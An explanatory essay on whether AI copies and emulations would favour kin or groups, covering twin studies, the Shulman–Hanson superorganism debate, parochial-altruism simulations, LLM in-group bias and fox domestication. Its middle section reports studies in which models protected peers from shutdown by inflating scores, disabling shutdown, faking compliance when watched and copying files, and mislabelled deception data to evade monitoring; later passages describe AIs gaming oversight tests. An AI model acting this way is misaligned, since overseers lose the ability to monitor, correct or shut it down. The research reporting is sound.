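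Living together for years might not change this. On Lieberman and colleagues' account, the brain adds up the time two children live together while their parents are caring for them, a period that ends in late adolescence. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, argues for an earlier cut-off. Among men who had not seen their mother care for their sister as a baby, those within about three years of their sister's age had a stronger aversion to incest. That result may not apply to generosity, since it concerns sexual aversion. But on either account, two emulations that first meet at 30 have met too late for their time together to count.

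Physical resemblance might make copies more altruistic toward each other. In some experiments, but not others, people were kinder to strangers whose faces had been altered to look like their own. Two Hanas with the same virtual face would look identical, but AIs without faces would lack this cue.

If Byrnes is right, an AI modelled only on the cortex would have no kin detector. Engineers could write one that compared the code of two minds, and it would be far more accurate than the human version. They would still have to decide how a match should affect the AI's rewards. They would also have to prevent forgery, because an outsider that faked a match would receive the same care as a copy, just as a cuckoo chick is fed by the birds whose nest it hatches in.

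### Cooperation between identical twins

Identical twins are the closest human equivalent of copies. In 1999 the psychologists Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger had about 100 pairs of twins play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins, but still sometimes betrayed each other. In 2018 Tornero and colleagues asked 1,443 twins what they would do for their twin. Identical twins were more willing than fraternal twins to sacrifice themselves, but no more willing to fight on their twin's behalf.

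Identical and fraternal twins both grow up together, so the length of their shared childhood can't explain the difference. Identical twins might feel more closely related because they look and act alike. They might also find it easier to guess each other's next move, which would help them cooperate in a game even if they cared no more about each other than fraternal twins do. Recent copies would be even better at guessing each other's moves.

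Twins who grew up apart are a better comparison for the two Hanas. In 2003, Segal, Hershberger and Arad surveyed such twins who had met as adults. The identical twins felt closer to each other than the fraternal twins did, and both kinds tended to feel closer to their twin than to the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. This suggests that copies could become close quickly without a shared childhood. However, the twins knew they were meeting their twin, many had hoped to for years, and they didn't have to share a job, a home or a bank account afterwards.

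Identical twins have a relatedness of 1, so Hamilton's rule would favour twins who valued each other's reproduction as much as their own. Real twins value it much less than that. Identical twins are rare, so there has been little selection for a special devotion between them.

### Shulman's superorganisms

If copying became the usual way for minds to reproduce, selection would have far more opportunity to favour altruism between copies. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

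Most of the advantage of a group of altruistic copies would come from being able to delete members freely. The group could save a worker's state at its most alert and use it to start a short-lived copy, which Hanson calls a spur, for each small task. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned best and delete the rest. But emulations that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape deletion.

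Deletion would also keep the group united. Copies start with the same loyalties, which the group can test thoroughly, and they can consent to deletion before experience changes them. Such a group could cooperate even where no court would enforce an agreement. For instance, if it had developed an unusually productive worker, its members could all refrain from making extra copies to keep the price of that worker's labour high.

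Shulman doesn't assume that emulations would have a kin detector that recognised copies. Some people already hold views like Parfit's, on which deleting one recent copy is a minor loss. Others would die for a cause, as some soldiers do, if other copies could carry on their projects. He adds that even a person who cared only about her own future selves would want them to care about each other. If Hana is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she does best if each will later help the other.

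Competition would then spread the trait. If wages barely covered the cost of running an emulation, as in Bostrom's scenario, a lineage with even a small advantage could outbid the others for hardware. A country that allowed superorganisms might overtake one that banned them.

It might also be at greater risk of attack. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Self-concerned individuals would regard a 90% chance of death as a disaster, but a superorganism could regard the losses as routine because it could soon replace the dead by running copies on new hardware. But he thinks superorganisms could keep peace agreements better than nations do. Joint teams of inspectors could examine each side's secrets, report only violations, and then be restored to a state saved before the inspection.

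### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that sharing values is an inefficient way to get minds to work together. Loyalty is stronger in families and firms than in nations, which suggests that it becomes harder to maintain as groups grow. Resetting copies to keep them loyal also erases what they have learned. If one Hana has become an expert in tax law and another in shipbuilding, merging them may be difficult, and a single version trained in both might do each job worse than the specialist. Hanson also suspects that making minds more loyal would make them somewhat less mentally agile.

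He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more easily. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed, including that it would end when the copy could no longer pay for its hardware. Competition would then favour minds that accept such terms peacefully, which is a much weaker requirement than devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other lineages, so applying the same rules among copies would take little extra effort.

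Shulman and Hanson both expect some extra cooperation among copies, but they disagree about how much. Shulman thinks superorganisms could dominate an unregulated economy and might eventually join to form a single world power. Hanson concedes in an addendum that copies trained for the same job would find it a bit easier to coordinate, but he expects organisations somewhat larger than today's.

Much depends on whether it would cost more to keep copies' values alike than to enforce contracts between them. Hanson's case looks stronger for ordinary business, especially in long jobs where experience matters, since few patients would choose a surgeon with no memory of past operations. Shulman's case is stronger in war and piracy, where contracts are hard to enforce.

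### Copies as separate people

Both sides may overestimate how long copies would stay on good terms. Two copies of Hana would agree about politics and music, but many quarrels come from selfish wants, which copying duplicates. If Hana wants to be rich, each copy will want the money for herself, and if she loves Leo, both copies will love him.

Learning could then make the two Hanas care less about each other. Suppose one Hana gives up 6 units so the other can gain 10. Together they are 4 better off, but the first Hana remembers only her loss. Because her brain learns from reward, she would gradually become less generous, even if she still believed sharing was right. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward might prevent this, because the other Hana's pleasure and gratitude would be rewarding too. But these rewards also operate between friends, so the two Hanas might end up only as close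 as good friends.

Before the copying, Hana could promise that both copies would share everything equally, and she would have good reason to, since she would become both of them. Afterwards, the copy who got the better job would remember the promise but have a reason to break it. Shulman's solution is to delete copies before they change, which works for a copy that exists for an hour but not for one that has a career.

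### Cheap trust and outside rivals

If loyalty within a lineage did last, its members could cooperate without the precautions that strangers need. Suppose a joint project earns 10 units, and partners who don't trust each other spend 3 units each on contracts and checks. Two loyal copies would keep all 10 units instead of the 4 left to strangers. A copy would therefore choose another copy even if the project would earn 15 units with an outsider, because only 9 would remain after the precautions. Other lineages would lose work even if nobody disliked them.

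Willingness to sacrifice for copies could make the rivalry between lineages violent. Suppose an AI would lose 1 unit by seizing a machine from another lineage, while its own lineage would gain 1.5. An AI that cared only about itself would leave the machine alone, but one that valued its copies as much as itself would take it, and would ignore the victim's loss unless it also cared about outsiders. The attacker wouldn't need to hate the victim, though hostility between unrelated groups could add to the conflict.

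Close copies would also share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all. And they could easily cooperate against the people supervising them, which matters because companies already use AI models to check the work of other models.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino, Siu et al., ICML 2026) found that some models already protect each other. The experiment tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7). Each model received a routine task, such as grading another agent's work or clearing files from a server. Doing the task properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. The researchers did not ask the model to protect this peer and told it only how the two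 had got on in the past, which they summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They inflated its marks, disabled the shutdown process, pretended to comply while someone was watching, or copied its files to another server. They did this more often for cooperative peers, at rates of up to 99%, but sometimes did it for uncooperative ones too.

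The rates varied widely between models and tasks. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, calling it unethical and asking that the peer be allowed an appeal. Having a peer also made most models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when a peer existed, compared with 1% when it was alone.

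In the standard set-up of *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, both agents were named after the same model family, such as Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2, so the models might have been showing something like loyalty to kin. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the same models, confirmed that models favoured peers they had worked well with, although some rates differed considerably from the originals. But it also found evidence against any special loyalty to AIs. When the researchers replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly across four models.

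Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had agents label transcripts to train a deception detector. Agents mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor the agents themselves, but in 7% when it would monitor a peer agent or a human employee. The agents favoured themselves but showed no sign of preferring another AI to a person.

Potter's team suggests that the models might be playing a role, repeating patterns from human writing, or applying too broadly what safety training taught them about avoiding harm. The team also doesn't rule out a real motive to preserve others. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the team's suggestion of "something resembling AI solidarity".

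Critics prefer simpler explanations. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai says he would expect these results from models trained on data from humans, who are "protective by default". Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks the study anthropomorphises models that are "just doing weird things". Others suspect that the models recognised the scenarios as tests. Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome without implying a motive, and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the team's research centre, also calls the term descriptive.

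The comparison with human employees fits mimicry or an overly broad idea of harm better than solidarity among AIs, because dismissal and shutdown can both look like harm to a trusted colleague. A single shared drive is also less likely because, in the replication, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more often, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less often.

Dawn Song, who led the original research, warns that a monitoring system fails if the monitor won't report its peers' faults. This is true whatever the monitor's motive. If the replication is right, an AI that assesses human staff might be just as reluctant to report a colleague it had worked well with.

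## Would group loyalty set populations of digital minds against each other?

People make sacrifices for teammates, fellow believers and compatriots as well as for relatives. Parochial altruism combines this loyalty to one's own group with hostility to other groups. If digital minds inherited both, a dispute over one data centre could draw in thousands of minds that had nothing to gain from it. If they inherited only the loyalty, they might favour their own group without wanting to hurt anyone outside it.

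### How war could favour loyalty

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles asked how such a costly trait could have evolved. In their computer simulation, 20 groups of 26 foragers reproduce, trade and sometimes fight. Each forager is either altruistic or not, and either hostile to other groups (parochial) or tolerant of them. Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant foragers have no quarrel with outsiders and non-altruists won't risk their lives for the group.

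Altruism fails on its own. An altruist gives up 1 unit to produce a benefit of 2, which all 26 group members share equally, so the altruist gets back less than 0.08 units. The group gains, but its territory supports a fixed number of people, so in peacetime a generous group can't outgrow a selfish one.

Hostility without altruism also fails. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant member gains 0.1 units from every tolerant member of the other group, for instance through trade. If the other group has 20 tolerant members, a parochial forager misses out on 2 units. A parochial non-altruist loses these gains and never fights, so the hostility doesn't help the group either.

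War lets the two traits spread together. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are parochial altruists. In the simulation, a hostile meeting between them leads to war one time in five. The war kills 14% of the fighters on both sides and, if the stronger group wins, half of the remaining losers. The winners' children then fill the empty places. Each parochial altruist would still expect to leave more descendants by becoming tolerant or selfish. But evenly matched groups avoid war, so groups with many parochial altruists mostly fight groups with fewer, and the benefits of victory go largely to other parochial altruists.

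The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, 4% of foragers were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike one, about two-thirds of foragers were parochial altruists and about three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Chance events occasionally moved the population from one condition to the other in under 200 generations. War killed 3.6% of the warlike population per generation, less than a third of what archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests for early humans, so the mechanism doesn't require an implausible number of deaths. Choi and Bowles stress that they haven't shown that genes for these traits exist. They also stress that teaching can easily redirect human hostility.

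More migration made war rarer in the simulation because it made the groups more alike. Digital minds that often moved between teams might become more peaceful for the same reason. But if each group consisted of copies of a different mind, the groups could differ as much as two minds can.

### Favouritism without war

Favouritism can also evolve without fighting. In a 2006 simulation by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, each agent on a grid had one of four colours, a rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour, and another for neighbours of other colours. Helping lowered the helper's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point and raised the recipient's by 3. Children started next to their parents and usually inherited their colour and rules. Over the last 100 of 2,000 rounds, 75% of agents helped only their own colour, 15% helped everyone, 8% helped nobody and 2% helped only other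 colours.

The colours may matter less than they seem to. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) found that cooperation in this simulation arose because children lived near their parents, not because agents could see each other's colours. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that more cooperation evolves when the groups are removed, and that favouritism depends on agents interacting mostly with close relatives. A digital mind's copies can start on any machine, so this kind of favouritism might not evolve among them unless their owners kept them together. The simulation also doesn't explain hostility, because its agents could withhold help but couldn't harm one another.

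### Insiders and outsiders in human experiments

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues randomly split schoolboys into two groups, but told them the split was based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. They then asked the boys to divide money between other boys whose names they didn't know. The boys tended to favour their own group, and some gave it less money than they could have to increase its lead over the other. Psychologists call these minimal groups because the members share only a label.

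Most of the bias in such experiments seems to come from extra kindness to insiders, even though wanting a bigger lead looks like hostility. In 2014 Daniel Balliet and colleagues combined 212 results from studies of cooperation. They found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations, but treated outsiders much like strangers whose group they didn't know.

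The gap between how people treated insiders and outsiders was 0.42 standard deviations in games where each player's result depended on the other's choice, but 0.19 when one player divided money. It was also larger when both players knew each other's group. This suggests that people favour insiders partly because they expect insiders to treat them well in return, which an AI could learn to expect without any special drive. However, these games involved only small sums, so they can't show how people feel about a group that has killed their friends.

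The hormone oxytocin once looked like a biological basis for this pattern. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism* describes three experiments in which Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave people a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo. Oxytocin increased trust and generosity towards insiders but not hostility towards outsiders. *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* reports that oxytocin made Dutch participants like other Dutch people more, and concludes that it doesn't change how people feel about outsiders.

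Later attempts to reproduce oxytocin's effects on trust have largely failed. By 2015, six studies had failed to reproduce the best-known result, that oxytocin makes people more trusting, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. A large study in 2020, which the original paper's senior author helped to plan, didn't support it either. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (2015), Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues twice failed to reproduce another large effect, on how securely people closed an envelope containing private information.

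These failures concern trust in general, but studies of group bias have also had inconsistent results. Terris, Beavin and colleagues (2018), in *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, measured oxytocin in the blood of 399 people before and after a task that made them think about their group. Those whose oxytocin rose made equally good offers to insiders and outsiders when the other person could refuse, though they still favoured insiders in one-way transfers. Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, link oxytocin's effect to changes in testosterone. An engineer therefore couldn't expect to create loyalty just by copying the oxytocin system.

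### What a partial copy would keep

Group loyalty may not need its own drive. A drive to favour, say, people who like Kandinsky would run into Byrnes's symbol grounding problem, but ordinary learning combined with the friend–enemy setting in his circuit for empathy could have much the same effect. If things usually went well for Hana around her teammates and badly around a rival team, the setting would come to depend on the team badge, even for people she had never met.

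This explanation may still fit Tajfel's minimal-group experiments, even though the boys in them favored their own groups without having any history with them. The boys had spent years in school classes and sports teams where members helped one another, and they may have applied what they learned there to the new groups.

An AI modelled only on the cortex could learn which group labels predict help, and would favour its own group as long as doing so served its goals. If engineers added only the friendly half of Byrnes's circuit, as he would prefer, the AI might stay loyal even when loyalty interfered with its other goals. It would then resemble the tolerant altruists that selection tended to eliminate in Choi and Bowles's simulation, so it might not last among minds that copied themselves freely.

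### What would mark a group

Digital minds could divide by code, developer, owner or task, and these divisions would often overlap. If two rival law firms ran the same model, each copy would have the same code as its opponent but the same owner as colleagues of a different design. Overlapping loyalties might keep any one division from leading to war.

Groups can also form without anyone assigning them. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026), the agents had separate tasks but used shared infrastructure as a message board. They divided up work, adopted one another's goals and sometimes described themselves as a "collective".

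Exact copying would make it more reasonable to judge a group by one member. If an AI cheats, its recent copies would probably do the same in the same situation, whereas a human cheat's neighbours may still be honest. A single betrayal could therefore turn one population against another. But this also gives each copy a stronger reason to be honest. Suppose a lie gains one copy 10 units, but other groups respond by withdrawing 0.1 units of trade from each of its 1,000 fellow copies. Those copies lose 100 units in total, so a copy that cared about its group wouldn't tell the lie.

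Inspectable code could help rivals trust each other, because an AI could show that it had no plan to attack. But the rival would have to understand the code, which is difficult with today's neural networks, and confirm that the AI was actually running it. The rival could also search the code for weaknesses or practise an attack on a copy. Shulman's joint inspectors, who would report only violations, could reduce this danger.

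### Bias learned from human text

Language models can pick up group bias from human writing alone. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to rate the sentences. In the 56 models they could prompt with only those words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human writing from the web, the figures were 68% and 70%. When the researchers trained some models further on partisan tweets, the figures rose to 361% and 550%, so the bias depends heavily on a model's training data.

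The bias also affects what models do. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points. The agents favoured their own group, but the bias disappeared when the researchers told them the other group was human.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to their own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. In a similar 1990 experiment with people, the figures were 32%, 58% and 8%. The models adopted outsiders' answers least often when the groups were just colours (4.2%). When the peers were labelled as human, the rate was 11.8%, not significantly lower than for unlabelled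 peers. This may be because training makes the models defer to people, or because they already treated the unlabelled peers as human. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the group effects.

Models also prefer text written by AI. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. The five models tested in the published version chose the AI's product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. The researchers warn that this preference could lead to discrimination against people in general.

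Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether models favoured their own writing over other models'. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so any loyalty to one's own model appears small. A shared taste for a certain style would explain the results, but they don't rule out a preference for AIs as a class.

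### Bias that arises through interaction

In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) followed populations of 20 agents for 500 turns. Each agent belonged to one of two arbitrary groups and could compliment, cooperate with, criticise or gossip about others. The agents showed no bias when the group labels were hidden. With the labels visible, agents from all six models tested directed more of their kind acts to their own group, but hostile acts did not increase. The recipients' trust grew too, so small differences built up into a trust gap of 0.014 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1.

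Limiting how often agents could cooperate didn't widen the gap, which is some evidence against the idea that scarcity causes favouritism. But the limit also restricted the acts by which agents showed favouritism, so it may have hidden an effect.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), Yujiao Chen separated the effect of a label from the effect of shared history. Agents in two arbitrary groups divided ten points between an insider and an outsider. When the agents could not keep any points, the label alone typically led the twelve most affected models to give the insider about 6 points more. When they could keep points for themselves, the gap fell to about 2. Ten rounds of earlier play then added roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the favouritism extended to strangers with the same label.

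Chen then wrote the histories instead of letting the agents create them. When the histories showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism almost disappeared. In all 15 models, agents favoured the other group when the histories showed their own group doing so. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in nearly all live games, but gave insiders 5.6 points more after reading a history of favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders but hardly copied favouritism. In the 11 stronger OpenAI models, an outsider's record of generosity outweighed the group label. These agents mostly conformed to what they had seen. Rewording the prompt removed the effect of history in some weaker models, so its exact size is uncertain.

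Language models may have learned to conform from human text, but rival camps can also form among agents that have never read any. Caticha and colleagues simulated simple learners that came to trust those who agreed with them and learned from those they trusted. The learners split into two camps even when none of them favored its own group. When enough of them were more tolerant of messages from their own group, the camps came to match the group labels. When this bias was strong enough, the learners trusted each other according to group label, regardless of opinion. A brain-inspired AI could therefore avoid the bias in human writing and still end up in a hostile camp.

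Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between agents can magnify, create or overturn a language model's biases, depending on how many agents there are. Testing one AI for group bias is therefore a poor guide to how a thousand will behave together.

### Whether loyalty would survive without hostility

Balliet's analysis and Lee's simulation both suggest that favouritism doesn't require hostility. Hu and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions reduced their hostility to outsiders but not their favouritism towards insiders. But hostility may sometimes be harder to remove. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports that such training often narrowed the gap in how positively models described insiders and outsiders, while a gap in toxic language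 tended to persist.

Hu and colleagues came closest to a direct test. Before training a small model on partisan tweets, they deleted praise for the party's own side, attacks on the other side, or both. Deleting either reduced the model's biases for its own side and against the other, and deleting both returned them to about their level before training, or lower. But the researchers measured both biases by comparing "We are" sentences with "They are" sentences, so a change in one kind of sentence could affect both measures.

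A better test would include strangers with no group label. Engineers could build agents with both halves of Byrnes's circuit, let them give up resources to help or harm insiders, outsiders and strangers, and then switch off the reward for an enemy's suffering. The agents' loyalty would depend on hostility if they began to treat insiders like strangers, but not if they still gave up more to help insiders.

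The researchers should repeat the test while the groups compete, since an outside threat might hold a group together. Chen found no general effect of this kind. When one group excluded and robbed another, the victims became more loyal in GPT-4o but less loyal in GPT-5.1. Repeating the test under competition would also show how much the groups still fought after the change.

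## Can drives be edited on purpose? The comparison with domestication

Breeders changed animals' inborn drives long before anyone knew which parts of the brain produced them. A sheepdog still stalks sheep much as a wolf does, but it rarely kills them. Engineers who want an AI with loyalty and no hostility would be attempting something similar. The best-documented effort to breed one disposition into an animal began in Siberia in 1959, and biologists still disagree about what it showed.

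### Breeding foxes for friendliness

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev suspected that selecting animals for tameness alone would also produce other features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears and patchy coats. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes how he and his successors tested this. They started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most from a fur farm. Each month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team sorted the foxes into three classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle put up with handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined at people. In the sixth generation, the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters.

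In a typical year, the team allowed no more than 4% or 5% of the male foxes and about 20% of the females to breed. They didn't train the foxes, which lived in cages and had only brief contact with people. To separate inheritance from upbringing, they gave newborns to foster mothers and moved embryos between females with different temperaments. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to the experimenter.

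That figure limits how fast breeding can work. Breeders use the formula

R = h²S

Here S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the share of the variation that is inherited, and R is the gain in the next generation. If the chosen parents scored 2 points above average for tameness and h² were 0.35, their pups would score about 0.7 points above average.

Elite foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts their share at 18% by the tenth generation, 35% by the 20th and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. The share was still about 70% as the experiment neared its 60th generation, so it seems to have levelled off.

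### Traits nobody selected

In the eighth to tenth generations, some foxes began to have white patches, floppy ears or tails that curled upwards. Shorter legs and tails appeared later. Most of these traits stayed rare, occurring in from a few foxes per 10,000 to a few per 100.

The foxes' development and hormones changed too. Ordinary fox pups start to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but the tame ones did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, their blood levels of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, were slightly more than half those of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations, the levels had halved again.

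In *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014) proposed a single cause for such changes. Neural crest cells form early in the embryo and migrate around the body. They become pigment cells, parts of the face and the core of the adrenal glands, which releases hormones that prepare an animal to fight or flee. Breeders who choose calm animals may be choosing those with weaker adrenal glands, and so with fewer or slower neural crest cells. The same shortage could leave patches of skin without pigment and ears too weak to stand up.

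The white patches fit this idea, because the gene that causes them delays migrating pigment cells by about two days. The stress hormones fit less well, because neural crest cells don't form the outer layer of the adrenal gland, which makes corticosteroids. The hypothesis can explain these hormones only through some indirect effect.

### The Canadian foxes

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Some farmers deliberately selected for white markings, and a 1922 photograph shows a fur promoter holding one of his foxes in his arms. Belyaev may therefore have made existing traits more common instead of producing new ones, which would explain why he got results so quickly.

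Lord and colleagues collected the published frequencies of several unselected traits.

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Chance alone could have produced the first two differences, large as they look, because both lines descend from few founders. Foxes also raise their tails when excited, so friendly foxes may simply hold their tails in a curl. Lord and colleagues argue that a true side effect of tameness should spread when selection begins, be more common in the selected animals, and appear most often in the tamest individuals. They found no species that met all three conditions. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, calls these criteria too restrictive because they exclude features that most domestic animals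 share.

In *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) accept that domestic animals share some core changes, including in brain and body size, but doubt that one mechanism explains them. In chickens, the same stretches of DNA at first seemed to control several domestic traits. After further generations of crossing shuffled the chromosomes, researchers found that these stretches contained separate genes lying close together. Traits can therefore change together without a common cause.

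There is better evidence that selection for tameness affects other behaviour. Researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, the birds became calmer and more tolerant of one another but explored less, and their motivation to perch and dust-bathe didn't change. The review concludes that domestication usually changes how easily a behaviour is triggered and leaves the basic motive intact. Reducing an AI's fear might likewise make it less curious without changing its other drives.

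### Whether humans tamed themselves

Some researchers think humans went through a similar process. *Molecules, Mechanisms, and Disorders of Self-Domestication* compares modern people with prehistoric ones and links self-domestication to a longer period of childhood socialisation and the development of language. Nobody was breeding humans, so the selection must have come from other humans. Richard Wrangham, who helped propose the neural crest hypothesis, suggests in his book *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) that groups of men repeatedly banded together to kill bullies. He thinks this made people less prone to angry outbursts but left them just as capable of planned violence, which the killings required.

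This is hard to test. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* reports critics' point that researchers can't directly examine neural crest cells in extinct humans. *Human Social Evolution* considers self-control as an alternative explanation for human peacefulness. An engineer trying to copy that peacefulness could weaken the rage circuit if people simply feel less rage than their ancestors did. But if people feel as much rage as ever and have learned to restrain it, the engineer would also have to reproduce the learning.

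### Friendly to the keeper

Belyaev's test measured how a fox behaved towards a person offering food. When the team tested tame pups in groups, they competed for the handler's favour and snarled fiercely at one another. If developers selected AIs for eagerness to please a supervisor, two of them might similarly undermine each other's work to win the supervisor's praise.

Friendliness to a keeper is also different from concern for him. An elite fox wants attention, but the test didn't measure whether it would respond to a keeper who was hurt. In Byrnes's terms, selection of this kind could produce something like Approval Reward without Sympathy Reward. The resulting AI would want its supervisor to be pleased with it, but would mind his being ill only if the illness stopped him from praising it.

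### Where engineers differ from breeders

Belyaev could choose only among the foxes he had, whereas an engineer can rewrite a reward function in an afternoon. Engineers could also avoid the confusion over the Canadian foxes by recording how an AI behaves before an edit, then changing one copy and leaving another unchanged. Repeating this with AIs trained from different random starting points would show which side effects were due to chance.

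But editing the reward function doesn't directly change what an AI has already learned. An AI that had spent years earning reward by defeating rivals might keep trying to defeat them after the reward stopped, because winning had itself become rewarding through secondary reinforcement. Such edits should therefore work best before training begins.

Selection by testing is also less reliable with a mind that understands the test. A month-old fox can't work out that biting will keep it from being bred. Suppose that, out of 100 versions of an AI, 10 accept human oversight, 10 object but recognise the test and behave well, and 80 object openly. The test removes the 80, but half of the 20 that remain still object, and repeating the test won't remove them.

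### Leaving out spite

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes editing the drives directly. He would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, but permanently keep the friend–enemy setting in his circuit for compassion on the friend side. The AI could still like some people more than others, but it would never be rewarded for anyone's suffering.

This would work only if compassion and spite can be separated, a question that also came up with the chicken genes and domestic traits. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce the friendly and hostile rewards, in which case engineers could copy one group without the other. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward share a circuit in his account, so it would be harder to give an AI compassion without also giving it a wish to be liked.

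Even separate groups of cells could affect each other. Byrnes guesses that the friend and enemy cells inhibit one another, as the cells that promote and suppress hunger do. If engineers copied only the friend cells, there might be nothing to inhibit those cells, and the AI could become too fond of people who meant it harm.

Byrnes thinks an AI without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But sympathy might not be enough. Suppose such an AI discovers that a clerk is stealing from pensioners who haven't noticed. Exposing him would make him miserable, and the pensioners are content for now. The AI would see a reason to act only if it thought ahead to when the pensioners' savings ran out, or if it took pride in honesty.

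Spite can also protect an AI that has it. Suppose one AI offers another a share of 10 units of computing time, and both get nothing if the second AI refuses. If the second AI cares only about its own share, it will accept 1 unit. If it also loses 0.3 units of satisfaction for every unit the first AI gets, it will refuse anything below about 2.3 units, so a first AI that knows this must offer more. But if the first AI misjudges this and offers too little, both get nothing.

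Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as a preference for frustrating other people's preferences for its own sake. It acknowledges that reducing spite could make an AI easier to exploit, but argues that this risk doesn't outweigh the benefits. One reason is that rivals would first have to believe the AI was less spiteful, and they might not.

An AI could also learn spite even if its developers had left it out. If they select agents by how far they outscore their rivals, taking a point from a rival is worth as much as gaining one. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests not selecting agents by relative performance, and filtering out human feedback that might encourage spite.

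### Recognising a feeling the AI has never had

Byrnes himself worries that an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. If Leo smiled because Mina had been humiliated, the AI might mistake his pleasure for innocent delight, and Sympathy Reward would motivate it to give him more of that pleasure.

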